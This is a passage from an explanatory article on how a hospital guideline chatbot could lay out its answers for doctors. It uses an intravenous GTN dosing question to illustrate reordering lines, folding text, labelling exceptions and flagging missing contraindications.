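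The UCLH doctors wanted to know why the chatbot had chosen its lines, so an obvious design to consider is one that shows an explanation. Explanations have sometimes helped physicians catch errors, but they can also make bad advice more convincing. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, describe one experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice, and another in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

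Putting the direct answer first and folding the rest behind a heading is also still a proposal. Unlike a second filter that deletes text, folding keeps every line within reach. In practice, though, a folded line that nobody opens is an omission. Suppose folding makes a doctor 5 percentage points more likely to notice each of three lines left on the screen, and 40 points less likely to notice a relevant line that it hides. These figures are invented. Folding then pays only if the average number of relevant lines hidden per answer is below

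$$\frac{3 \times 0.05}{0.40} \approx 0.38$$

If the hidden lines matter ten times as much as the visible ones, the limit falls to about 0.04 hidden lines per answer, or one in every 27 answers. Designers can therefore hide routine follow-up advice fairly freely, but should keep contraindications visible.

Exceptions and patient groups are easy to mark if the guideline already names them in its headings. A model that adds the labels can get them wrong, and a label such as "adults with normal kidney function" on the wrong line may be worse than no label. Labels also don't make a short answer safe. One answer out of six had major omissions with the *SafeLLM* prompt that labelled safety-critical sentences and asked for a minimal answer.

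A link to the full guideline is easy to add, but it helps only doctors who click it. It should open at the relevant line, because a doctor who lands at the top of a long document has to search for that line again.

Finally, a tool should be able to report that it found nothing. In *SafeLLM*, adding "none of these" to the list of topics would be a small change. The model would sometimes choose that option by mistake, and the doctor would then have to search manually, but that seems better than showing the doctor a page of instructions for a different disease.

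### The GTN answer, rearranged

The UCLH chatbot's answer about the intravenous dose of GTN is a good candidate for these changes. In Ive and colleagues' paraphrase, the answer is about 170 words long and gives the recommended starting rate after about 125 words. A doctor reading from the top at 200 words a minute would reach the blood pressure target for hours two to six after 15 seconds and the starting rate after 38 seconds.

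Only one doctor was timed on the three fixed questions about severe hypertension. Answering them by hand took 178 seconds, or about 59 seconds per question. The chatbot took 38 seconds for all three, or about 13 seconds per question. Including reading time, the doctor would finish the line of the chatbot's answer that gives the starting rate after about 52 seconds, only slightly sooner than by hand. If that line came first, the doctor would finish it after about 15 seconds. Reordering the lines would therefore save more time than making the model respond instantly.

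The table shows one possible arrangement, which no clinician has tested.

| Position | Guideline text | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Start at 1–3 mg an hour | Answers the question |
| Directly below | Put 50 mg of GTN in a total of 50 ml of saline | Needed to set the pump |
| Directly below | Change the rate by 1–2 mg an hour every 15 minutes, within 1–10 mg an hour unless a consultant decides otherwise | Needed within 15 minutes |
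| In view, with its exception | Lower the mean arterial pressure by at most 20% in the first hour, unless the patient has an aortic dissection | Tells the doctor when to stop increasing the rate |
| Folded | Later targets, a second drug, the change to tablets | Needed hours later |
| In view, marked "after 24 hours" | Avoid using GTN for longer than this | Easy to forget the next day |

The dilution has to stay beside the dose because the pump runs in millilitres:

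$$\text{pump rate (ml/h)} = \frac{\text{dose (mg/h)}}{\text{concentration (mg/ml)}}$$

At 50 mg in 50 ml, the concentration is 1 mg/ml, so a dose of 1 to 3 mg an hour is also 1 to 3 ml an hour. If a ward diluted the same 50 mg to 250 ml, the correct rate would be 5 to 15 ml an hour, and a doctor who copied the rate in ml from the screen would give a fifth of the intended dose.

Whether to show the first-hour blood pressure target is harder to decide. It doesn't answer the question, so including it lowers precision, and a strict layout would collapse it. But the doctor will adjust the drip after 15 minutes and needs to know what pressure to aim for. The exception for aortic dissection should appear in the same sentence as the target.

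The chatbot also introduces its lines with "Please follow the steps below". This presents every line as an instruction, when the doctor needs to filter them because often more than half are surplus. "Lines from the severe hypertension guideline that may apply" would be more accurate and take no extra work.

A tool connected to the drug chart could show a red pop-up if the patient had recently taken sildenafil, and could delay the 24-hour reminder until the drip had run for most of a day. Without that connection, it can still flag what is missing from an answer. The chatbot's answer contains no contraindications to GTN, and a doctor may assume there are none. Whenever that category is empty, the tool could print "No line on contraindications selected: check the drug reference". It should avoid the shorter "No contraindications", because the model may have failed to pick the line.
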